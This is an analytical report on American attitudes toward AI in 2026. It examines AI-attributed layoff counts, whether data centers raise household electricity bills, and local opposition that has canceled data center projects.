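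Democrats may not have had an advantage on AI itself. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters in a September New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more to handle it. After the election, the campaign group Climate Power publicized an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Climate Power had a reason to promote that number, and the two polls covered different voters. They may also both be right, because a voter can trust Republicans more on AI and Democrats more on data centers.

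Lundry interprets this as an "affordability election", in which data centers were the part of the squeeze on household budgets that voters could see and vote against. In TrueDot.ai's survey, 28% said the feeling that politicians weren't listening had affected their vote, and 23% cited the data centers themselves. Voters also sided with opponents of data centers in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. A low-priority opinion seldom decides a vote for Congress, which has to cover every issue at once, but it can decide a ballot measure on a single issue, where a majority wins even if its members don't feel strongly.

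The evidence therefore suggests that dislike of AI in general is broad but shallow. Opposition to data centers is stronger and has already become a political force. It could influence policy even without deciding many elections, because candidates in both parties have learned that they can criticize data centers with little political risk.

General opinion of AI may also be growing more negative, though unevenly. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, whose party will control Congress, considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

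## Layoffs attributed to AI

In the spring of 2026, American employers named AI as a reason for job cuts far more often than ever before. Counts of these AI-attributed layoffs are based on what companies announced, so they can't show whether software took over anyone's work.

### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts

Most of the figures in the news come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help departing workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. AI first appeared among the reasons in May 2023, with 3,900 cuts, according to Shin's *The A.I. job culling has already begun* (2023).

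Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) sorts the year's job cuts into 24 categories by reason, including AI, bankruptcy and avian flu. Older kinds of automation fall under a separate category, "technological update", which had only 1,353 cuts in the first five months of the year. The categories add up exactly to the total, so Challenger must assign each cut a single reason.

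Companies often have several reasons for layoffs. In April's *Challenger Report* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that chemical companies had mostly cited AI for their cuts but that foreign competition was also forcing them to shed workers. Attributing all of those cuts to AI overstates its role, though it did play a part.

The exchange operator CME Group (2026) also warns that the count doesn't separate cuts planned for next month from cuts planned for years ahead, or layoffs from jobs that companies leave empty when people quit. The count also leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches. Some announced cuts never happen, and Challenger notes that some of the workers it counts will take early retirement offers.

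The count also excludes people whom a company decides not to hire. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs chief executive David Solomon said the bank's hiring would "contract a little" over the next three years, according to The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026). Solomon had spent months arguing that people greatly overstate AI's effect on employment. Whatever the reason for the contraction, the bank can hire fewer people without announcing layoffs.

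### The figures for 2026

| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The figures for January and February, July, and August and September come from subtracting one of Challenger's year-to-date totals from another. AI was the most common reason given for layoffs in each month from March through June. The May figure is the highest on record, but Challenger published it on June 4, more than three weeks after YouGov finished its interviews, so the latest count available to respondents was April's.

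The monthly figures swing so much because a few big announcements can dominate them. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) counted only 142 AI-attributed cuts that month, out of 54,836 for the whole of 2025. The count was thirty times lower in October 2026 than in May, but AI surely did not become that much less useful to employers.

Technology companies including Block, Snap and Atlassian cited AI for large layoffs in 2026, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In November, companies in other industries also cited AI. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble named it among its reasons for shrinking its product supply workforce by 20% to 30%, and the insurer Allstate cited it as a factor in its cuts, as Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reported.

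Procter & Gamble's plan runs until 2030, but it probably explains much of November's jump. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reported 15,790 job cuts that month in Ohio, where the company is based, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger sometimes records cuts in the state where a company has its headquarters, so many of these jobs may be elsewhere.

Through November, employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 and 214,218 since 2023. Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs separately counted 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Challenger's total for the same period is 193,226, about 15,000 lower. The gap is hard to explain because Goldman has not shown how it counts, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*.

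A third tally, Duarte's (2025) *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, is much higher. The page, last updated in October 2026, counts more than 170,000 affected employees in 2026 alone, compared with Challenger's count of about 120,000 at that point. Duarte includes layoffs blamed on automation as well as AI, but Challenger's automation category is far too small to explain the difference, so the two must also differ on which announcements they count.

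Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) gave 107,094 AI-attributed cuts since 2023, but the firm's own figures for 2023 to 2025 and for the first quarter of 2026 add up to 99,470. The difference of about 7,600 matches January's AI-attributed cuts, which Challenger may have counted twice. The total in its June report is consistent with the rest of the series.

### AI-attributed cuts and all layoffs

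The Economist said in its May editorial that roughly 2 million Americans are laid off in a typical month. At that rate, there were about 84 million layoffs over the 42 months of Goldman's count, and employers publicly blamed AI for about one in 400. At 1.5 million layoffs a month, the share would still be about one in 300.

In the record month of May 2026, AI-attributed cuts came to about 2% of a typical month's layoffs. The 40% in the headlines was AI's share of the 97,006 announced cuts that Challenger counted, which equal only about 5% of a typical month's layoffs. Challenger itself blurred the distinction between announced cuts and layoffs when it wrote that employers had cited AI for "22% of all 2026 layoffs", since that figure is a share of announced cuts.

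Employers publicly blamed AI for one in 400 layoffs, but it may have contributed to many of the rest. A small company that lays off two clerks after buying a chatbot subscription has no reason to announce the cause.

By the end of October, employers had attributed more of the year's job cuts to market and economic conditions (130,531) than to AI (121,401). In April, Andy Challenger also pointed to tariffs and the war in Iran, according to CBS News (2026).

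### AI washing

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. A chief executive who hired too many people or lost customers can present the resulting layoffs as modernization. Platformer says companies do this in the hope that their share price will rise. Investors do sometimes reward companies for a connection to AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* reports that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move from footwear to AI. Allbirds was changing its business rather than explaining layoffs, so its example shows only that companies have an incentive to link themselves to AI.

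It can be hard to decide what counts as AI washing, because AI can cause layoffs without taking over the work. A company that spends billions on chips and data centers may cut staff to pay for them. Andy Challenger said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" was going to it. In March he had said that technology companies were replacing some coding work with AI, while other industries were still testing what it could do. If a company cuts staff to pay for AI, AI is a cause of the layoffs, but a newspaper reader will probably assume that AI now does the work.

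Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests testing an individual company's explanation by checking whether its plan names the work that AI will change. A plan that doesn't name this work looks like ordinary cost cutting. An outsider could also check whether the AI system was in use before the layoffs, and whether it can handle the kind of work the laid-off employees did. If the company later hires contractors for the same tasks, its explanation was probably wrong, or at least premature.

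The national totals give a rougher check on whether AI is adding to the usual layoffs. If it were, total announced cuts should have risen along with those attributed to AI. From January through May 2026, employers announced 397,755 cuts, only about 12,000 more than in the same months of 2024, although they cited AI for 87,714 of them. They had cited AI for 16,989 cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined. Cuts for all other reasons must have fallen by between 63,000 and 76,000, depending on how many of those 16,989 came in the first five months of 2024.

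Some employers may have started to blame "AI" for job cuts they would once have called "restructuring". But cuts for other reasons might have fallen anyway, since hiring had picked up by the spring, and the totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing 2026 with 2025 doesn't help, because mass layoffs of federal workers raised the 2025 total.

Some employers may also avoid citing AI as a reason for layoffs. Half the country is pessimistic about the technology, so a company that sells to the public could prefer to blame the economy. This would lower the count of layoffs attributed to AI, while AI washing raises it, and nobody has measured either effect.

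### What payroll and unemployment data show

Payroll records don't depend on the reasons employers give for layoffs. In June 2026, a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson released data on 4.6 million workers in 730 occupations, which Platformer summarized. Studies of this kind rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and compare employment changes in the more and less exposed ones. They capture hiring freezes as well as layoffs, because both leave fewer people on the payroll.

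Among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs, employment was shrinking by 3.8% a year. Among workers of all ages, employment in exposed jobs shrank by only 0.2% over the year, while employment in the least exposed jobs grew by 0.1%. A later Stanford study, from August, found that employment among young workers in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal.

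If AI is eliminating jobs, beginners are losing the most, and they may never appear in a count of layoffs. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with other occupations can't prove that AI is the cause, because the two groups differ in many ways. Most of the exposed occupations are office jobs done on a computer, so other problems in office work would look much the same in the data.

One such possibility is remote work, to which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes much of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates. This is plausible, since beginners learn a lot from colleagues sitting nearby and are harder to train from a distance. But the effect of remote work is difficult to separate from that of AI, because jobs that people can do from home tend to be the ones AI can help with. A test could compare jobs exposed to AI that are still done in an office with those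 that have gone remote. If young workers' job prospects are worsening equally in both, remote work is the weaker explanation.

Goldman's economists also see real but narrow effects, with weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August they called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October they had also noticed them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). As of June, the bank's model estimate of the net loss in affected industries was about 11,000 jobs a month, while the country as a whole had been gaining an average of 76,000 a month in 2026.

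AI also creates jobs, though mostly for different people. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected to data centers has grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the general trend in construction. A laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician on a Louisiana building site, and the construction jobs end when the building is finished.

These layoffs had not produced high unemployment by May, when the rate was 4.3%. The day before YouGov began its interviews, the government reported 115,000 new jobs for April, more than economists expected. Roytburg (2026), in *The job market is healing for everyone*, described office workers as an exception because the information and finance sectors had been losing jobs every month for more than a year.

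By November unemployment had fallen to 4.0%, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment can fall even when employers cut jobs because the rate counts only people who are looking for work.

Layoffs on this scale are too small to show up in the national unemployment rate. The American labor force numbers about 170 million. If every AI-attributed cut announced in 2026 had happened at once and nobody had found another job, the rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A low rate therefore rules out a jobs crisis but not serious harm to particular groups. People who lose work may suffer for a long time. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's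 finding that displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and older hit hardest.

### How layoffs could affect opinion

Someone could turn against AI after losing a job to it or seeing a friend lose one. Others might do so after reading about layoffs at companies they have never dealt with, or hearing an executive predict much worse to come.

Losing a job to AI, or knowing someone who did, can explain very little of the 71%. By the end of April 2026, employers had attributed about 121,000 job cuts since 2023 to AI, and the country has roughly 240 million adult citizens. If each of those workers had 20 close friends and relatives, with no overlap, about 1% of adults would have known someone affected. Even if the true number of losses were ten times higher, the share would be about 10%.

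More people have a personal reason to resent AI if failed job searches count as well as layoffs. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and gets no interviews hasn't lost a job to AI in any official count, but may well blame it. That would help explain why opinion has worsened most among young adults, even if the New York Fed is right about remote work, because people's opinions depend on what they believe the cause to be. AI washing, in which employers falsely blame AI for layoffs, can also make people resent it.

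News of other people's layoffs reaches far more of the public, and the timing partly fits. Just before the May poll, headlines reported that AI had been the leading reason for job cuts for a second month. But the longer record fits badly. Pew's measure of concern about AI had already made its big jump by the summer of 2023, when employers had barely begun to cite AI as a reason for cuts. AI-attributed cuts then multiplied, but overall concern hardly moved, even in the survey Pew began after the record figure for May had made the news.

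Layoff news may have had more effect on what people expect to happen to jobs. In both Quinnipiac and Gallup polls, the share of Americans who think AI will reduce the number of jobs rose between 2025 and 2026. But people could also have got that expectation from forecasts, which involve many more jobs than the layoffs do. In June 2026, Goldman raised its estimate, saying generative AI could displace over 9% of US jobs. PYMNTS changed "could" to "will" in its headline, *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Fifteen million is about 70 times the number of AI-attributed layoffs that Goldman had counted by October.

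That forecast came too late to influence the May poll, and Goldman's own chief executive was less worried about jobs that month. Still, it shows that the future looks different to someone who follows predictions rather than layoffs. People may also draw conclusions from their bosses' attitudes. Platformer notes that executives are consistently more excited about AI than their employees, and suspects that executives see it as a way to spend less on labor.

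The polls behind the "hate wave" coverage don't separate these influences. One indirect clue is that people are gloomier about the job market than about their own jobs. In YouGov's surveys, workers were hardly more concerned about their own jobs and hours in April 2026 than in July 2023, although almost all AI-attributed layoffs happened in between. If people were judging mainly by what they saw at work, their concern should have grown. Quinnipiac did find an increase, so this evidence is not conclusive.

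An experiment could better show whether layoffs, the blame placed on AI, or predictions of job losses make people more likely to say "too fast". A pollster could randomly divide people into four groups. The first would read about a company that laid off 500 people and blamed AI, and the second would read about the same layoffs blamed on weak sales. The third would read a forecast of job losses that mentioned no actual layoffs, and the fourth would read nothing. The pollster would then compare how the groups answered the pace question.

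Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that layoffs drove the mood in May is weak. Too few people had lost jobs for personal experience to explain the 71%, and a majority already wanted AI to slow down in 2023. In the May poll, people who were very worried about jobs were much more pessimistic about AI, but they were worried about what might happen to their families. Layoffs probably gave people a recent example of what they feared, and that example was probably most persuasive to young people looking for office work.

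## Electricity prices and the blame put on data centers

Few Americans have lost a job to AI, but nearly every household pays for electricity, so bills could sway far more people than layoffs do. The average residential price was 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025, according to the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), a monthly forecast from the US Energy Information Administration. The November edition forecasts 18.2 cents for 2026. For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly the average, the increase since 2024 would add about $15 to the monthly bill.

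It is harder to say how much of that is due to data centers, because a new data center can push other customers' bills up or down.

### How a data center can raise a household's bill

In most of the country, power plants sell electricity in a wholesale market. The market's operator calls on the cheapest plants first and pays all of them the price of the most expensive one it needs. Suppose customers in a region are using 10,000 megawatts and the last plant needed charges $40 per megawatt-hour. A data center then connects and draws another 500 megawatts, so the operator has to call on a plant that charges $50. Over one hour, the existing customers' extra cost is

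10,000 MWh × ($50 − $40) = $100,000

The data center pays $25,000 for its own electricity, a quarter of what it adds to everyone else's costs. If the price stayed $10 per megawatt-hour higher all month, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours would pay $9 more.

Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The auction that has caused the most anger is run by PJM, which operates the grid and wholesale market covering the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. Its price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–2025 to $329.17 for 2026–2027, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), an article for the Illinois consumer group Citizens Utility Board. For a household that uses 2 kilowatts (0.002 megawatts) when the grid is busiest, capacity would cost about $1.76 a month at the earlier price and $20 at the later one.

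The auctions rely on forecasts of demand, so prices can rise before anyone has built the data centers. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that didn't exist yet, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. Customers won't start paying for that auction until June 2027.

Data centers also need new power lines and substations, and utilities often spread the cost over all their customers. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a resident of Wake County, North Carolina, who complained to local media about a proposed data center there. She said developers don't pay for the improvements: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

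### How a data center can lower it

Much of the cost of a power grid stays the same however much electricity people use, so a new customer can lower the price for everyone else by paying part of that cost.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so that each one carries 5 cents of fixed cost. A data center running steadily at about 230 megawatts buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $40 million a year to the utility's fixed costs, and it pays the same rate as everyone else, the new figure is

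$1.04 billion ÷ 22 billion kWh = 4.7 cents per kWh

The household using 900 kilowatt-hours saves about $2.50 a month. But if the data center needs $200 million a year of new equipment, the figure rises to 5.5 cents and the household pays about $4 more. The break-even point is $100 million, because the data center's 2 billion kilowatt-hours then carry 5 cents each, like the rest. In general, the rate falls if

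added cost ÷ added sales < existing cost ÷ existing sales

But large customers usually pay lower rates than households. If the data center contributed only 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to fixed costs, it would bring in $40 million. That would just cover the cheaper of the two connections, so other customers would save nothing.

### Price rises before the AI boom

The average US electricity price rose 21% between November 2020 and November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. EIA's figures show a rise of about 10% between 2024 and 2026. Heatmap compares single months while EIA compares annual averages, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but prices seem to have risen about twice as fast just before the AI boom as they have in the past two years.

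Utilities were charging more to maintain and upgrade an aging grid. In the West, they also had to pay for wildfire insurance and burying power lines. Fuel added to the cost in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of natural gas, which many power plants burn.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that electricity rates grew more slowly than core consumer prices from 2021 to 2024, by 5.2% a year compared with 5.8%. California added few data centers for its size, but its rates rose by nearly 40%, largely because of wildfires. Virginia's rates rose by about the national average, even though data centers use more than a fifth of the state's electricity.

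### Estimates of the effect of data centers

Comparing two states can't establish whether data centers raise electricity prices, because developers may choose places where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Researchers have tried to account for this in different ways, and their findings conflict.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide. The estimate comes from a model of which power plants run in each hour, with prices recalculated after removing data centers' estimated demand. The percentage increase in household bills would be smaller, since bills also cover delivery. The model leaves out capacity charges and new power lines, so the true cost could be higher. But it also assumes that the same power plants would exist without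 data centers, and if data centers encouraged companies to build some of them, the estimate is too high.

Watten and colleagues found that data centers reduced average residential electricity rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Most of the researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities. Their method relies on a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable along the highways and data centers need that cable, so states with more miles in the plan attracted more data centers. The plan itself should have little effect on today's electricity prices once the researchers allow for each state's population and economy.

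The 6% figure is based on an estimate for 2015–2024. The paper's estimate for 2019–2024 alone is half as large, which would make the reduction about 3%. Simpler comparisons in the same paper that did not use the highway plan found effects close to zero. The evidence for a large saving is weaker than the 6% figure suggests, but it also gives no sign that data centers raised household rates nationally before 2025.

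The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kay and colleagues measured how wholesale prices change when demand rises and the power plants stay the same. Watten and colleagues measured what households pay after utilities have built new plants and spread their fixed costs over more sales. Their data also end in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. They warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the savings. In a summary of the study, they add that the effect may not hold for the much larger data centers now planned for AI.

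Other research also suggests a small effect overall, with exceptions. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have below-average price increases. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the consultancy E3, notes that the PJM region was an exception. It also cites a working paper by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng that found a small average increase in local rates after a county got its first data center.

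### The PJM region

The clearest evidence that data centers are raising costs comes from PJM. The table shows the cost of wholesale power there in the first half of each year, in dollars per megawatt-hour. The figures are from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the company that serves as PJM's market monitor.

| Part of the cost | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
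|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Monitoring Analytics calculated that the 2026 total would have been $103.40 if data centers had not raised capacity costs. The difference of about $11 would add about $10 to the monthly bill of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours, if its supplier passed on the full amount.

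That effect accounts for at most 29% of the increase in the total. Most of the rest came from energy, whose price averaged $155 in January but $40 to $48 from March to June. That pattern looks more like the result of an expensive winter than of data centers, which use electricity all year, although their constant demand makes winter shortages worse. Utility Dive (2026) notes that the $11 excludes any effect of data centers on energy and transmission prices, so their full share is probably higher.

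Data centers account for a much larger share of the charges in the capacity auctions themselves. Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion to them over four auctions, or 46% of all capacity charges. Sherman reports that customers of the two big Illinois utilities are paying 29% to 50% more for supply than two years ago, largely because of capacity prices. One utility is in PJM, and the other is in a neighboring market with its own auction.

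### What could happen next

Texas has the largest concentration of data centers after the Virginia area, but Kay and colleagues estimate that the centers have added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices there. They think this is probably because Texas has built new power supply faster than any other state.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if developers built all 371 data centers announced in Texas, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $15 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. If companies could build gas plants next to the data centers, the increase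 would fall to 0.92 cents.

Developers are unlikely to finish every project they announce, but in the model, even a quarter of the announced demand raises wholesale prices by 0.67 cents, more than half of the 1.12-cent increase from the full amount.

National forecasts vary widely. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Kay and colleagues project increases of about 20% to 50% by 2028, depending on how many data centers companies build and how heavily they use them. People who worry about data centers and electricity bills may therefore be thinking of future costs.

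### Who blames data centers

Embold Research polled 4,118 registered voters for Heatmap Pro from May 15 to 28, 2026, by texting them a link to an online survey. The margin of error was ±1.6 points. Respondents were given about a dozen explanations for rising electricity prices and chose whether they blamed each one "a lot", "a little" or "not at all".

More than half of respondents blamed the construction of new data centers "a lot" for electricity prices, up from 28% in August 2025. Data centers moved from near the bottom of the list of causes to the top. The poll also found a similar jump in opposition to having a data center nearby.

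Respondents could blame any number of causes "a lot", so the result doesn't mean that half of voters consider data centers the main cause. The poll also listed data centers as a possible cause, which some respondents might not have thought of on their own. But the August poll appears to have used the same format, so the format wouldn't explain the increase of more than 20 points.

Prices rose far less than blame did over those nine months. Politics and news coverage probably explain part of the difference. *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) reported that Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025 after promising to shield households from price increases caused by data centers. Both states are in the PJM grid region, where the complaint is most justified. Voters elsewhere may have heard about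 the problem there and assumed that data centers were raising their own bills too.

Heatmap's regional results fit that explanation. Data centers drew the most blame in every region except the West, where the oil and gas industry was one point ahead. Their effect on prices varies much more by region. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers raised wholesale prices by more than 10% in the area that includes northern Virginia and by about $4 per megawatt-hour in the Northwest, but by less than $1 in Texas and most of California.

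The poll's regions are too broad to show whether blame follows local prices, since the South includes both Virginia and Texas, and the West includes both California and the Northwest. Heatmap could break down the answers by grid operator. If blame does follow local prices, it should be much higher in PJM than in Texas.

Among voters aged 18 to 34, 67% blamed data centers "a lot", compared with 44% of those over 65, who were more likely to blame the aging grid. The national evidence better supports the older voters' explanation. Democrats were more likely to blame data centers (62%) than Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement (40%) or other Republicans (45%), though blame had roughly doubled in every group.

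### Promises that data centers will pay their own way

In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Heatmap describes as a voluntary agreement to pay the full cost of connecting data centers to the grid. A promise limited to those costs would protect households from paying for new lines, but not from higher wholesale and capacity prices. In the Texas model, wholesale prices make up about two-thirds of the increase.

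Oregon and Vermont have passed binding rules to protect other customers from the costs of data centers. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought financial commitments from large new customers, such as long-term contracts or minimum bills, which a data center has to pay even if it uses less electricity than planned. If the data center in the earlier example closed and stopped paying, the remaining customers would have to cover the $40 million a year the utility spends to serve it, and the household's bill would be $1.80 a month higher than before the data center arrived. A long enough contract would prevent this.

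Monitoring Analytics wants to move data centers into a separate capacity auction, so that they pay for the capacity they need without raising the price for everyone else. Sherman points out that blocking a nearby project does little to lower a household's bill, because capacity auctions cover several states and utilities share delivery costs across their whole territory.

The idea that data centers should pay has wide support. Half of respondents to a Consumer Reports survey called it unacceptable to pass the costs on to residents (Corbett, 2026, *New Consumer Reports Study Shows Americans Don't Want To Pay*). The Rainey Center, a right-leaning policy group, found that voters became more supportive of AI data centers overall after hearing about policies such as the pledge. Its president, Sarah Hunt, told Heatmap that people don't oppose data centers but are "opposed to paying for them on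 their power bill".

That claim goes further than the finding. People may react differently to a promise described in a survey than to the same promise made by a company while their bills are going up. In a more demanding test, researchers would tell some respondents only about the pledge and others also about the costs it leaves out.

### Why the 71% can't be linked to electricity bills

The May Economist/YouGov poll didn't ask about electricity bills, and Heatmap Pro's poll began four days after YouGov finished its interviews. A pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to find out whether those who blame data centers for their bills are more likely to say AI is moving too fast. The results by age are a reason to doubt a simple connection.

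| Group | Blame data centers "a lot" (Heatmap Pro) | AI is moving "too fast" (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest adults | 67% (18–34) | 64% (18–29) |
| Oldest adults | 44% (over 65) | 79% (65 and older) |
| Democrats | 62% | 77% |
| Republicans | 40% (MAGA), 45% (other) | 68% |

Young adults were the most likely to blame data centers, just as they were the most worried about jobs, but they were the least likely to say AI is moving too fast. Anger about bills therefore can't explain why older people were the most critical of AI's pace. The differences between parties, however, run in the same direction in both polls.

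People may also keep the two subjects apart, as Yglesias argued in February. The researcher Andy Masley later reviewed polls on opposition to data centers and concluded that higher bills and noise mattered more than skepticism about AI, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* adds that political affiliation made little difference.

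YouGov could do a rough check with its existing data by comparing how people in PJM's territory and people elsewhere answered the question about AI's pace. About a fifth of Americans live in PJM's territory, so that sample would be small, and the two groups would have to differ by about eight points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

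## Canceled and contested data center projects

Neighbors who oppose a data center can sometimes stop it, because most projects need a zoning change or a permit from elected local officials. Axios cited a count of projects blocked by local opposition as evidence that hostility to AI was having consequences.

### Heatmap Pro's record

At least 20 data center projects were canceled after local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, a quarterly record, according to a count Heatmap Pro published on May 6. Together they were worth $41.7 billion and would have needed 3.5 gigawatts of electricity. Heatmap counted 25 canceled projects in all of 2025, six in 2024 and two in 2023.

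A canceled project is one that its developer withdrew or officials rejected for good. Heatmap separately logged about 100 new fights in the same quarter, but those projects are still contested, and the opponents may lose. Counting them as cancellations would make the opposition look five times as successful as it was.

The record came from the number of cancellations, not from larger projects. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have needed 4.7 gigawatts in total, Gizmodo reported, or about 188 megawatts each. The 20 canceled in early 2026 averaged 175 megawatts.

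Heatmap Pro's researchers continuously survey public officials, regulatory filings and local news, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). They count projects canceled "after sustained local opposition", which shows that the opposition came first but not that it was decisive. A developer may cancel during a protest that would have failed, because it can't get enough electricity or has lost its main tenant.

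Project Jarvis, a proposed data center in Florida, shows how hard it is to tell whether local opposition stopped a project. It accounts for $13.5 billion of the $41.7 billion, almost a third. The developer withdrew it amid protests, while Florida was considering new state rules for data centers. Those rules could have led the developer to withdraw even if nobody nearby had objected. But public anger may have been one reason for proposing the rules, so the opposition may also have affected the project through them. If developers also withdrew from parts of Florida where nobody was protesting, the proposed rules were probably enough to stop a project.

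Without Project Jarvis, the number of canceled projects falls only from 20 to 19, but their value falls to $28.2 billion, so the number depends less on this one project than the value does.

### Why Data Center Watch's total is three times as large

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, also tracks local opposition. Its *Q1 2026* reports at least 75 canceled or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, for the same three months. This total differs from Heatmap's mainly because it includes delays. A project held up by a lawsuit for six months before construction begins would count in Data Center Watch's total but not in Heatmap's.

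Delays made up most of Data Center Watch's first total. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covered two years and found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, so 28% of the value was blocked. Applying that share to the first quarter of 2026 gives

0.28 × $130 billion = $36 billion

which is not far from Heatmap's $41.7 billion. The mix of delays and cancellations may have changed since the first report. Still, the two trackers probably disagree much less about cancellations than their headline figures suggest.

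Other trackers found fewer cancellations that winter. By late February, Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) had identified four cancellations in 2026 in which public opposition played a key role, and four more projects that were unlikely to go ahead. Axios reported that the research firm Sightline had nine canceled projects in its database at about the same time, and that it said most troubled projects faced delays instead. Both counted a month before the quarter ended, so their lower figures don't show that Heatmap's was wrong.

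The later figures are harder to compare.

| Period | Heatmap: canceled | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 25 projects | 48 projects, $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 20 projects, $41.7 billion | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | – | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | about $130 billion | – |

The 2025 figures for Data Center Watch come from Fortune (2026), and those for April to June come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The value of disrupted projects fell by almost half between the first and second quarters. It was also lower than in the second quarter of 2025, when Data Center Watch counted $98 billion and said opposition was accelerating. Because the totals vary this much from quarter to quarter, any claim about a trend needs to cover several quarters.

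The value of data center projects canceled in the third quarter of 2026 was about double the quarterly average for the first half of the year. Heatmap's third-quarter figure, $130 billion, comes from a new compilation published in October, which put cancellations in the first nine months at $260 billion or more. That leaves about $130 billion for the first half, or $65 billion a quarter. The third-quarter figure is three times Heatmap's figure for the first quarter, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the new compilation drew on public records and financial information and produced larger numbers than other estimates.

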